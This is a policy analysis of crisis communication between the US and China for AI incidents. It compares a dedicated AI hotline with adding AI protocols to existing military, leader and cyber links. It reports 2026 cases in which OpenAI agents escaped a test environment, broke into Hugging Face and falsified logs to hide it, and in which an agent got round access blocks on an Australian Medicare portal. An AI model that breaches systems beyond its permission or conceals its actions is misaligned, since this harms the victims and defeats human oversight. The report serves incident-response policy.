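# A separate AI hotline or AI on existing military and cyber crisis links

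## Crisis links between states and the choice for AI incidents

A crisis link is a line of communication that two governments set up in advance so that officials know whom to contact in an emergency. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. Governments have since built other kinds of link, mostly for nuclear weapons, armed forces that operate close to each other, and computer attacks. They can now also use crisis links to warn each other about AI incidents. An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm and needs an urgent response.

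Such events have already happened. In 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In that case, one country's software was inside another country's public records, and officials in Canberra would have wanted to know quickly what it was and whether it was still running.

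Two governments that want to warn each other about the next AI incident have to decide beforehand which line to use. They can open a new one or use a link they already have. The United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for AI incidents, so the question is most pressing for them, but any two states with AI companies or computer networks could face it.

### Hotlines, centres, directories and dialogues

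A hotline is a standing direct link between named offices of two governments, kept for urgent messages. It need not be a telephone. The first US–Soviet hotline carried text. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an article on why Beijing so often leaves American calls unanswered, quotes the reason, which was that text would "allow time to carefully read and then respond". The United States and China have several hotlines. A secure telephone link between the two presidents dates from 1998, the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) between the defence ministries from a 2008 agreement, and a cybercrime hotline from 2016.

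A notification sent over the line is a factual message that an incident has happened or may be under way. It does not assign blame or start a negotiation. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, draws a similar distinction for companies between information sharing, which is informal and continuous, and incident reporting, which means sending a formal message to an authority after a specific event that meets defined criteria. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, borrow this distinction but prefer the word "notification", because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands and they want the exchange between the two governments to be voluntary.

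A notification centre is a staffed office that exchanges such messages round the clock in agreed formats. The model is the nuclear risk reduction centre (NRRC), which the United States and the Soviet Union first set up under a 1987 agreement. A hotline may sit idle for months, but a centre handles messages on ordinary days, so its staff can discover a confusing form or a failed circuit before a crisis.

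The choice between building a new crisis link and upgrading an existing one dates back to at least the early 1980s. A report bearing the names of Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner recommended an arrangement for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange information on actions that the other side might misinterpret. At the same time, the Department of Defense urged President Reagan to add a fax capability to the existing hotline (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

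Some links consist only of points of contact listed in a shared directory. A point of contact is a named office or official whom other states may approach about an incident. There is no permanently open line, so a state with a problem looks up the entry and then calls or writes. For a cyber incident, the contact may be a computer emergency response team (CERT), the technical office that handles cyber incidents for a country or organisation.

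A regular dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings with an agenda. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University have convened American and Chinese experts for unofficial talks on AI in national security, which helped to prepare a meeting of the two governments in Geneva in May 2024. The governments had not resumed that official dialogue when Tech Policy Press published *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* ahead of the 2026 summit in Beijing. Diplomats can tolerate a gap that long between meetings, but on a hotline it would mean that nobody was there to answer.

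*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives the example of one of the many autonomous systems that the United States plans to deploy malfunctioning in the South China Sea or losing contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military wants the Chinese military to know that the system's behaviour is unintended. With a hotline, an American officer would tell a Chinese officer this. With a notification centre, the Americans would send the message as a form, with fixed fields for the time and place. With a directory, they would have a name and number to call, but nobody might answer. Delegates to a dialogue would not discuss the incident until their next session, which might help prevent another but would be too late to help with this one.

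### Four arrangements

Two governments can use crisis links to handle AI incidents in four basic ways. One is a dedicated channel, which is used only for AI incidents and has its own contacts, message forms and rules. For example, the US State Department could use such a channel to warn the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI incident.

Another option is to add a protocol to an existing link, so that governments would report AI incidents over it in agreed message forms. Ruhl suggests that Washington and Beijing sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement, which dealt with messages about nuclear weapons accidents on a hotline that was then eight years old.

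The remaining two options both send different kinds of AI incident to different domains, but they differ in who does the sorting. In a split by domain, the sender has to pick the right line. Military AI incidents go to defence links, cyber ones to cyber links and the rest to another office, so a stray drone swarm would be reported through the DTL and an AI agent inside a bank's network through the cybercrime hotline. With a shared front desk, one office receives every AI notification, passes it to the right domain and remains answerable for it. A duty officer there might hand a report of an AI agent loose in hospital computers to the national CERT, but would still take the foreign government's follow-up calls.

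Splitting AI incidents between a civilian and a defence line puts a burden on the government that may know least, because it must match an incident it does not yet understand to another state's bureaucracy. Some incidents may also be covered by neither line. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through eight successive criteria for deciding whether an AI incident calls for an international response. One case, which concerned military AI targeting, was excluded at the second criterion because their framework defers to existing regulations that leave out military systems. They were testing reporting rules, not hotlines, and a civilian regulator has good reasons to stay away from military AI. But if the civilian line follows such a rule, somebody has to check that the defence line takes the incidents it excludes.

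The published proposals mostly combine these arrangements. Ruhl would accept either a new line for civilian and military AI or an explicit agreement to use the existing ones. Karson and Koh want a dedicated civilian channel but would handle clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms, so their scheme partly divides incidents by intent instead of by domain. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, start from regular meetings, which would produce notification procedures, among other things. They would use new arrangements for most incidents, and add a protocol to the DTL and other existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

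The US and Chinese governments may be drifting towards using both a separate AI channel and military crisis links. At the September summit they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported, and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. If the memorandum covers drones and the AI channel does not, the two countries will have divided AI incidents by domain, even if nobody chose to. The choice between a new hotline and the existing links is therefore better made separately for each kind of incident, with agreement on who decides in doubtful cases.

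### Six tests for a link

Any link, old or new, can be put to the same six questions:

1. Reach: who can the caller get hold of, and can that person act on the message?
2. Speed: how long does it take before that person has the message?
3. Understanding: does the person who answers know what the message means?
4. Survival: does the link go on working through a political quarrel?
5. Answerability: does one office have the duty to send, receive and reply?
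6. Contradiction: can two links carry messages that do not agree with each other?

Leaders with the authority to respond to an AI incident tend to lack the technical expertise to understand it, while engineers at a CERT tend to have the expertise but not the authority. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had in mind a more ordinary incident, in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country, and he thought handling it would need dedicated technical staff. Karson and Koh regard the lack of specialised expertise as one of the main faults of the existing US–China links. They add that the two governments have no shared definitions of an AI incident,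 so even two competent engineers might misunderstand each other.

Reach also depends on which states a link connects. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that a system trained by a third state's leading AI laboratory has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into systems linked with critical infrastructure. In the scenario, China calls the United States. That call may well be worth making, but it leaves out the government with authority over the laboratory.

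Ruhl thinks that the two countries might have only minutes in such a case. The DTL, according to Karson and Koh, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Even if Ruhl's estimate is too short, two days is a long time for software that copies itself. The answer could also be slow even if the connection is fast. Freeman and McFarland explain that in the Chinese system nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. A junior official who did so would risk a charge of foreign influence, they add. One remedy they take from Ruhl is a text link that lets the receiving side acknowledge a message without formally replying. When the sender is only notifying the other side and not seeking a concession, an acknowledgement might be most of what it needs in the first hour.

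The US–China record is worst during political quarrels. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart over the DTL, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Karson and Koh conclude that an AI channel should sit in civilian agencies because military channels are especially easy to disrupt, though they concede that no US–China channel is immune. Triolo was moderately hopeful that an AI incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. There is no evidence yet on whether it would, because no such channel has been through a crisis.

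Making one office answerable for the channel is difficult because no single ministry is in charge of AI. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that oversight in China is divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the science ministry and other bodies. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken publicly about the channel, while Karson and Koh would have the State Department lead. If several offices are allowed to send a warning, each may assume that another has already sent it.

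Two agencies of the same government may also send conflicting messages about an incident. For example, a defence ministry might report over a military line that its drones have malfunctioned, while the country's cyber agency reports over another line that it suspects a break-in. Both accounts may be honest at the time, but the government receiving them has to decide which to believe and may suspect a cover story. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's autonomous agent incidents, finds that the organisations responsible failed to coordinate. It compares this with disaster response, where the growing number of channels and actors made coordination impossible until responders agreed on a standard procedure. Israeli and Jordanian responders once practised such a procedure across their border for a simulated earthquake. The comparison concerns laboratories and regulators more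 than foreign ministries, but states also need an agreed procedure, in their case a rule about which message counts. A second link is useful because a government that has closed one line may leave the other open, but without such a rule it also makes contradictory messages more likely.

All six tests assume that the sending government knows about the incident. Often it will depend on a company to tell it, and without an arrangement for such reports, even a government with a perfect hotline could learn of its own incident from the other state. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and Triolo thinks both countries would need such a requirement before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) outlines a domestic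 arrangement in which AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs.

As of December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has published rules for their channel. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on 3 October that the United States had yet to make its proposal. On 10 November Bessent again described a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shenzhen summit nine days later produced a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Officials writing the rules would do best to classify the incidents first, then test how the military and leader hotlines,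 the nuclear centres and the cyber contacts would handle them. Only then can they judge what a separate channel would add, which ministry should be responsible for the call, and how to route an incident that belongs to several domains.

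## Sorting the AI incidents that would need a call

The American and Chinese governments each described their new channel in a single sentence, and neither sentence defines an incident. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", SI being the administration's term for AI, and the Chinese State Council wrote of a channel for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A duty officer who does not know what counts as an incident will either call about everything or wait for permission before calling.

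A Chinese proposal in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) would cover major AI safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by the most advanced models, significant cyber events involving AI, large AI failures in critical infrastructure, and notices of vulnerabilities. These five headings are a reasonable agenda for negotiators, but one event could fall under four of them, and an official could not tell from them which line to use. To choose a line, it helps more to ask who would learn of an incident first, how long a call would remain useful, and who abroad could do something about the incident.

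### Six kinds of incident

When a military drone malfunctions near foreign ships, their crews may notice as soon as its operators do and have only minutes to decide whether to shoot. The ships' commanders are the people abroad who can help, and the natural line to them runs through the defence ministries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. Treasury Secretary Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the two leaders agreed in November that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, although no written statement from the talks includes this. Even if both armies keep to the agreement, a patrol drone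 that drifts off course is not a major operation, so the other side would still need a call.

A civilian AI agent that enters foreign computers looks at first like any other hacker. The owner of the computers may notice within minutes or not at all. The developer's records would show what the agent did, if someone checked them. The owner can shut the agent out and the developer can switch it off, so each government has something to ask of the other. CERTs and cybercrime police already handle such requests.

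Thieves might also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's supervision. The developer would probably discover the theft first and would have to act quickly, because nobody can recall the copies once they have spread widely. Before then, foreign police and hosting companies could seize or block a server, so the cybercrime hotline is the closest existing link. But Washington would be reluctant to use it to tell Beijing about a theft, because it suspects China of copying American models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy these models by distillation, which means training one model on another's output, and said that the Chinese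 government was probably aware of it.

An attack by criminals or terrorists using AI is an easier subject politically. Xiao considers misuse by non-state groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Bessent named the same concern after the May summit. The first to learn of such an attack may be the victim or the company whose model the group is using. To be useful in a cyberattack, a call has to come within hours. With a biological plot, there could be days or weeks if someone spots the preparations, and foreign health authorities would need the warning as well as the police.

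An AI fault in nuclear warning or command leaves the least time to respond. If software that sorts sensor data reported missiles that did not exist, its operators would see the alarm first without knowing it was false, and the other country might see only that bombers or submarines were moving. Only national leaders and their most senior commanders could do much within minutes, so the leaders' hotline is the closest match, with a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) for a written message. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but human control does not prevent a leader from acting on a false warning.

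The hardest incident to place is loss of control at a developer. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes loss of control as the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct. The developer's staff would probably find out first, unless the system hid what it was doing. Nobody knows how much time there would be to respond. The foreign governments best placed to help would be those with copies of the system running in their territory. If the developer is in a third country, as in Ruhl's scenario, a line between Washington and Beijing would not reach the government that most needs the call.

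Experience supplies few of the times in this table, and apart from those for civilian agents they are rough estimates.

| Incident | Who learns of it first | How long a call is useful | Who abroad can act | Closest existing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military autonomous system malfunctions near foreign forces | The operating unit or the forces nearby | Minutes to hours | Commanders of those forces | Defence link, such as the DTL |
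| Civilian AI agent enters foreign computers | The victim, the developer or, for weeks, nobody | Hours to days | Network owner and CERT; the developer's government | Cyber hotline or CERT contacts |
| Thieves take model weights | The developer | Hours, until copies spread | Police and hosting companies | Cybercrime hotline |
| Non-state group attacks using AI | The victim or an AI company | Hours for a cyberattack; days or weeks for a biological plot | Police, CERTs, health authorities | Cybercrime hotline; public health contacts |
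| AI fault touches nuclear warning or command | Military operators | Minutes | National leaders and senior commanders | Leaders' hotline; NRRC |
| Loss of control at a developer, possibly in a third country | The developer's staff | Unknown, perhaps minutes | Governments with authority over the developer or the computers in use | None close; cyber directories reach the most countries |

The military and nuclear incidents begin inside a government, so some official already knows about them. The other four usually begin in a company or on a victim's network, and officials have to learn of them from someone else. Two incidents in 2026 show how badly that reporting can fail.

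### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment while trying to solve cybersecurity tasks. According to the company's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

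Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. They were OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not know this either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave, the company first contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, to ask whether it was among those affected. On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents, and it announced this on 21 July.

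Suppose that Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. On 16 July Beijing's cyber officials would have called their American counterparts to report a cyberattack by an unknown party. On 20 July Washington would have reported an AI test that had gone wrong, perhaps through a different ministry and over a different line. Until somebody noticed that the two messages were about the same event, Chinese officials would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and been unable to tell whether this was an accident or an operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers it unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

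OpenAI had earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. A better hotline would not have helped at that stage, because the people who had the facts did not think they had an incident.

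### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did less damage and took much longer to become public. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It ran into blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way round them. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

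OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed what it called billions of agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which show that OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The responsible minister admitted that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, began verifying it after the weekend, and told the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the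 email.

News of the breach took 93 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to identify the breach and at least 29 more to tell the Australian government, which accounted for the last nine. A hotline between Washington and Canberra could have shortened only those nine days, unless OpenAI had told American officials sooner, which depends on what companies must report to their own government.

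The wording of the email also affected where it went. OpenAI mentioned that one of its models was involved but described a "security vulnerability", and the cyber staff treated it as one. They tested whether the weakness was real and began to repair it. An AI specialist might have asked at once where else the company's agents had been. Albanese later named three other Australian websites that the agents might have visited, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, although his deputy, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared to have been entirely normal.

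Hugging Face detected an intrusion by AI agents but did not know who was running them. Services Australia noticed nothing for twelve weeks, then saw a flaw in an old server. In each case, only the developer had the records that could show the event was an accident involving its own AI, and reading them took a while.

### Proposed thresholds

Whether either incident would justify a message between governments depends on where they set the threshold. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set it high, requiring a discrete event that endangers human life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow-onset problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. The experts who spoke to VOA had other tests in mind. Triolo's example of an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites would set the threshold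 much lower. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident. Sisson sorted incidents by cause, separating accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test and almost certainly fail Chan's, since Marles called its impact "relatively minor". It would probably fail Elmgren and Koh's as well. Albanese ordered an urgent review, but the breach was already over by then. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to judge. It meets Triolo's test if the victim is in the other country. It also involved hundreds of agents and the production systems of a widely used platform, so officials might disagree about whether it needed a large-scale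 response. Sisson would class both cases as accidents during research, but neither victim could have known that at the time.

A high threshold protects the people on duty from trivial calls, but officials often learn how serious an incident is only when it is too late for a warning to be useful. With a threshold as low as Triolo's, the channel might carry many messages about agents that strayed onto a website and did no harm. Those would be a nuisance by telephone but tolerable in writing, and regular traffic would keep the staff in practice, which Elmgren and Koh want. They propose three tiers that determine when and how the two governments use the channel. The governments could build on that idea with two thresholds. Unauthorised access by an agent would be enough for a written notification, while danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response would justify waking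 somebody with a call.

The American government has suggested its own test, which is whether an incident could threaten national security. The Straits Times reported that Bessent spoke on 20 September of a notification system for such AI incidents, without saying how it would work. Each government would decide for itself what threatens its security, and it might well decide that telling the other side was the greater threat. MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the two governments can agree on much in advance. They think Triolo's more ambitious idea, that the governments define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, is too much to hope for in the next phase of the talks. They would prefer regular contact between technical experts, perhaps with a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something extraordinary or urgent happens. This could start without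 an agreed definition. It would work well between experts who know each other, but less well for a night-shift officer who has never spoken to the person at the other end.

Elmgren and Koh are right to keep slow-onset problems off an emergency line, because a duty officer can do nothing about them that night. But a slow problem can lead to a sudden one. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May, two months before they reached Hugging Face. Signs like that could go on the agenda of the regular dialogue. Kelly and colleagues have a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, which they took to Shanghai and Beijing in April. It draws on how intelligence agencies watch for signs of a coming crisis.

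### Signs of a bad sorting rule

Officials must be able to apply a sorting rule during an emergency, before any investigation is over. Rules that require attribution don't allow this, because officials must first establish who was behind an event and whether they intended it. Two examples are the category "attack by a non-state group" and Sisson's division between accidents and deliberate attacks, which are better suited to a report written six months later. Xiao warns that on the first day, distrustful governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an intentional attack, and that an accident could lead to retaliation. If officials had to settle that question before calling, they would be unable to call when it could help most.

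Elmgren and Koh exclude attacks attributed to a state. This rule also depends on who caused an incident, but an official who does not know who was responsible can still call, and nobody has to argue about blame on the channel. A hostile government might exploit this by passing off an attack as a malfunction to gain time. But it could tell the same lie over any existing line, and a message that lists times and affected systems at least gives the other side something to check.

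Rules can also fail because they depend on facts that only a company holds. A foreign ministry cannot file an event under "loss of control" if the developer has not told anyone that it lost control. Companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies also have their own sorting rules. Six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Cases that affect a third party go onto a "Slow Track", as Tom's Hardware reports, apparently for security reasons. Delaying publication is sensible, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help other attackers. But a foreign government needs to hear about those cases before the others, and it would hear about them last if it relied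 on what companies publish.

A better rule is to sort incidents by what the caller can see: which systems are affected, where they are, whether the event is still going on, and what the caller wants the other side to do. The caller can leave the cause blank and add it later in a second message with the same reference number. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have sent this notification on 16 July with only the developer's name missing. Washington could then have asked American AI companies to check their records, four days before OpenAI found out by chance.

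## Whether military and leader hotlines can carry AI incidents

A notification that gives only the affected systems, their location and the caller's request is short enough to send over any line two governments already share. Leader and military hotlines are the natural ones to try first because they are encrypted and reach people who command armed forces. The oldest of them also offers a precedent, since the two governments that share it once extended its use to a new kind of accident.

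### The link between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It had two terminals with teleprinters, a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Each side wrote in its own language, so the Soviets supplied Russian teleprinters for Washington and the Americans supplied English ones for Moscow. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, a message took a few minutes to arrive, and the recipients then had to decode and translate it.

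The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, also obliges each government to keep the link working continuously, to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, and to name the agencies responsible. Washington assigned this work to the military. A declassified memo in the National Security Archive (1977) describes a main terminal in the Pentagon's command centre, a second in Maryland and a third at the White House. Official messages were to go through the Pentagon unless the president or his national security adviser ordered otherwise. The U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* reports that operators at both ends tested the line every hour for 50 years.

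Even so, the first message in a real crisis nearly stalled at the Pentagon. In an interview that George Washington University has put online, Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, recalls a call from the Pentagon's duty officer early one morning in June 1967. War had broken out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier was on the hotline for President Johnson, and the officer wanted to know what to tell him. McNamara, who had not known that the hotline ended in the Pentagon, asked why the officer was calling him. If staff could be this unsure about the world's most famous crisis link, they will need practice with a rare message about AI.

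The two leaders exchanged 20 messages in the five days before the Six-Day War ended, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six-Day War*, nevertheless judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and even less useful when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. Slow follow-up is the bigger problem for AI incidents, because a notification needs no negotiation. A warning that arrives in three minutes does little good if the engineers who could confirm it have to wait a week for the records.

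### Adding nuclear accidents to the hotline

At first the governments could use the hotline for any emergency, but they had no duty to report anything over it. That changed during the arms control talks of the following years. One US-Soviet working group looked for ways to improve the line, while another worked out what the two sides should tell each other after a nuclear incident. The governments signed both resulting agreements on 30 September 1971.

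The Accidents Measures Agreement covers nuclear incidents, and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives its full text. Each party must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The party that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless. Notification is also required if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, when this could lead to war. In less serious nuclear incidents, either party may offer or request information. The parties send urgent messages mainly over the hotline and may send others by any means, including through their embassies.

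Much of this agreement would suit military AI. It covers "unexplained" incidents, so an officer can report one before anybody knows the cause. An AI version could require each government to report any unexplained behaviour by a military system under its control that the other side might take for an attack, and to try to shut the system down.

The 1971 agreement's approach fits civilian AI less well. The US and Soviet governments owned every weapon it covered, so their own officers would normally be the first to know about an accident. Neither Washington nor Beijing owns the models that its companies build. OpenAI took up to 55 days to identify its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and during that time American officials would have had nothing to report, even if they had a duty to notify immediately.

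Ruhl's proposed AI agreement could go beyond accidents to include notices of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, as the 1971 agreement included notices of planned missile launches. But planned events do not need a hotline. Washington and Moscow later agreed to send their launch notices through the nuclear risk reduction centres, as a United Nations copy of that later agreement shows.

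The companion 1971 agreement on improving the line contains a rule that an AI protocol could borrow. Each country could have several terminals, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* requires that only one location be connected to the circuits at a time. This prevents two offices in the same capital from sending conflicting messages over the hotline at the same moment, though they could still contradict each other through an embassy or some other line.

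### How a call to Beijing works

President Clinton said at a joint press conference with President Jiang Zemin that a leaders' hotline with China would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022). The two governments set up that hotline in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) ten years later. On the DTL's first call, in April 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated his Chinese counterpart on his promotion (DVIDS, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

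A DTL call begins with a request from one capital to the other. If the other agrees, the two officials talk over encrypted lines. Ordinary calls require 48 hours' notice, which Karson and Koh hold against the DTL. During a crisis, however, "a call may be requested without advance notice," according to the annex on crisis notification, published by the USC US-China Institute. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and either side may propose a lower-ranking or alternative officer if the first choice is unavailable. The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the request. Nothing in the pact stops top officials from talking immediately, according to *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

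So Karson and Koh overstate the delay, but the DTL is still slow. A ministry could reply after 23 hours and still comply with the annex, while a destroyer captain with a stray drone overhead may have only a few minutes to act. The mechanism is also voluntary and covers military crises, so it gives no one a clear right to use the line for an incident involving a civilian AI agent in a hospital network.

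For an AI incident, the written request for a call might be more useful than the call itself. The request has to state the reason for the call, the names of the officials and the proposed time. Under an added protocol, the Pentagon could also use it to report that it lost contact with one surveillance drone at 14:20 and that the drone is not responding to commands, give its last known position, and ask Chinese forces to keep clear. The Chinese ministry would then have the facts even if its minister never took the call, provided that the person who opened the request was allowed to forward it to the fleet.

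### Which calls got through

American accounts of China's silence in crises often mix refused hotline calls with other failed attempts at contact. The table separates the two as far as the public record allows.

| Crisis | Attempt at contact | Over a hotline? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Yes, according to Karson and Koh | Jiang does not take the call for several days |
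| 2001: a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the Chinese foreign ministry | Accounts conflict | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| 2009: Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | US officials call Chinese officials | Unclear | The two sides talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | Radio messages to the Chinese vessel | No; the DTL was apparently not in use | The crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
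| October 2020: China fears a US attack | General Mark Milley calls his Chinese counterpart | Reportedly the DTL | The call gets through |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The US defense secretary and Milley try to reach their counterparts | Unclear | They cannot reach them |
| February 2023: a US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The US defense secretary calls the Chinese defence minister | Yes, the DTL | The minister refuses the call |

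The sources disagree most about 2001. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, while Pacific Forum says that nobody used that hotline and that China answered no calls for 24 hours. The 12-hour figure for the ambassador's call comes from Freeman and McFarland.

Only the calls of 2020 and 2023 can be tied to the DTL with any confidence, and one of them got through, which is very little evidence for judging the link. Ruhl adds that most crisis communications are classified, so there may have been successful calls that were never made public. But David Sedney, who negotiated the DTL for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff picked up for test calls and holiday greetings. When an American raised anything more sensitive, they promised to call back once their leadership was ready, but didn't.

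The 2016 seizure is the closest of these cases to an incident with a military AI system, since it involved an uncrewed vehicle. The drone had not malfunctioned, so the case does not test how a warning about a malfunction would be sent or received. Still, the crew that had the drone acknowledged American sailors by radio, and the DTL played no apparent part.

The refusals stem partly from Chinese officials' need for permission from above, but Freeman and McFarland also describe a policy behind them. In their account, Chinese leaders see hotlines as seat belts for speeders, encouraging the United States to take risks near China's coast because it can talk its way out of an accident. A Pentagon call to explain that a surveillance drone had strayed towards Hainan would fit that suspicion, and China might answer that the drone should not have been there at all.

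The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* adds that Beijing tends to answer when it fears escalation and to stay silent when it does not. This fits the two DTL calls. In 2020 Chinese officers seriously worried about an American attack, and Milley allegedly promised to call ahead if one was coming. By the 2023 call, the United States had already shot down the balloon. If the pattern holds, Beijing would probably answer a call about an AI incident that looked like the start of an attack, and might ignore one about an incident that merely embarrassed Washington. But an American commander could not safely assume that silence meant the Chinese were calm, because their officers might be alarmed and still waiting for permission to speak.

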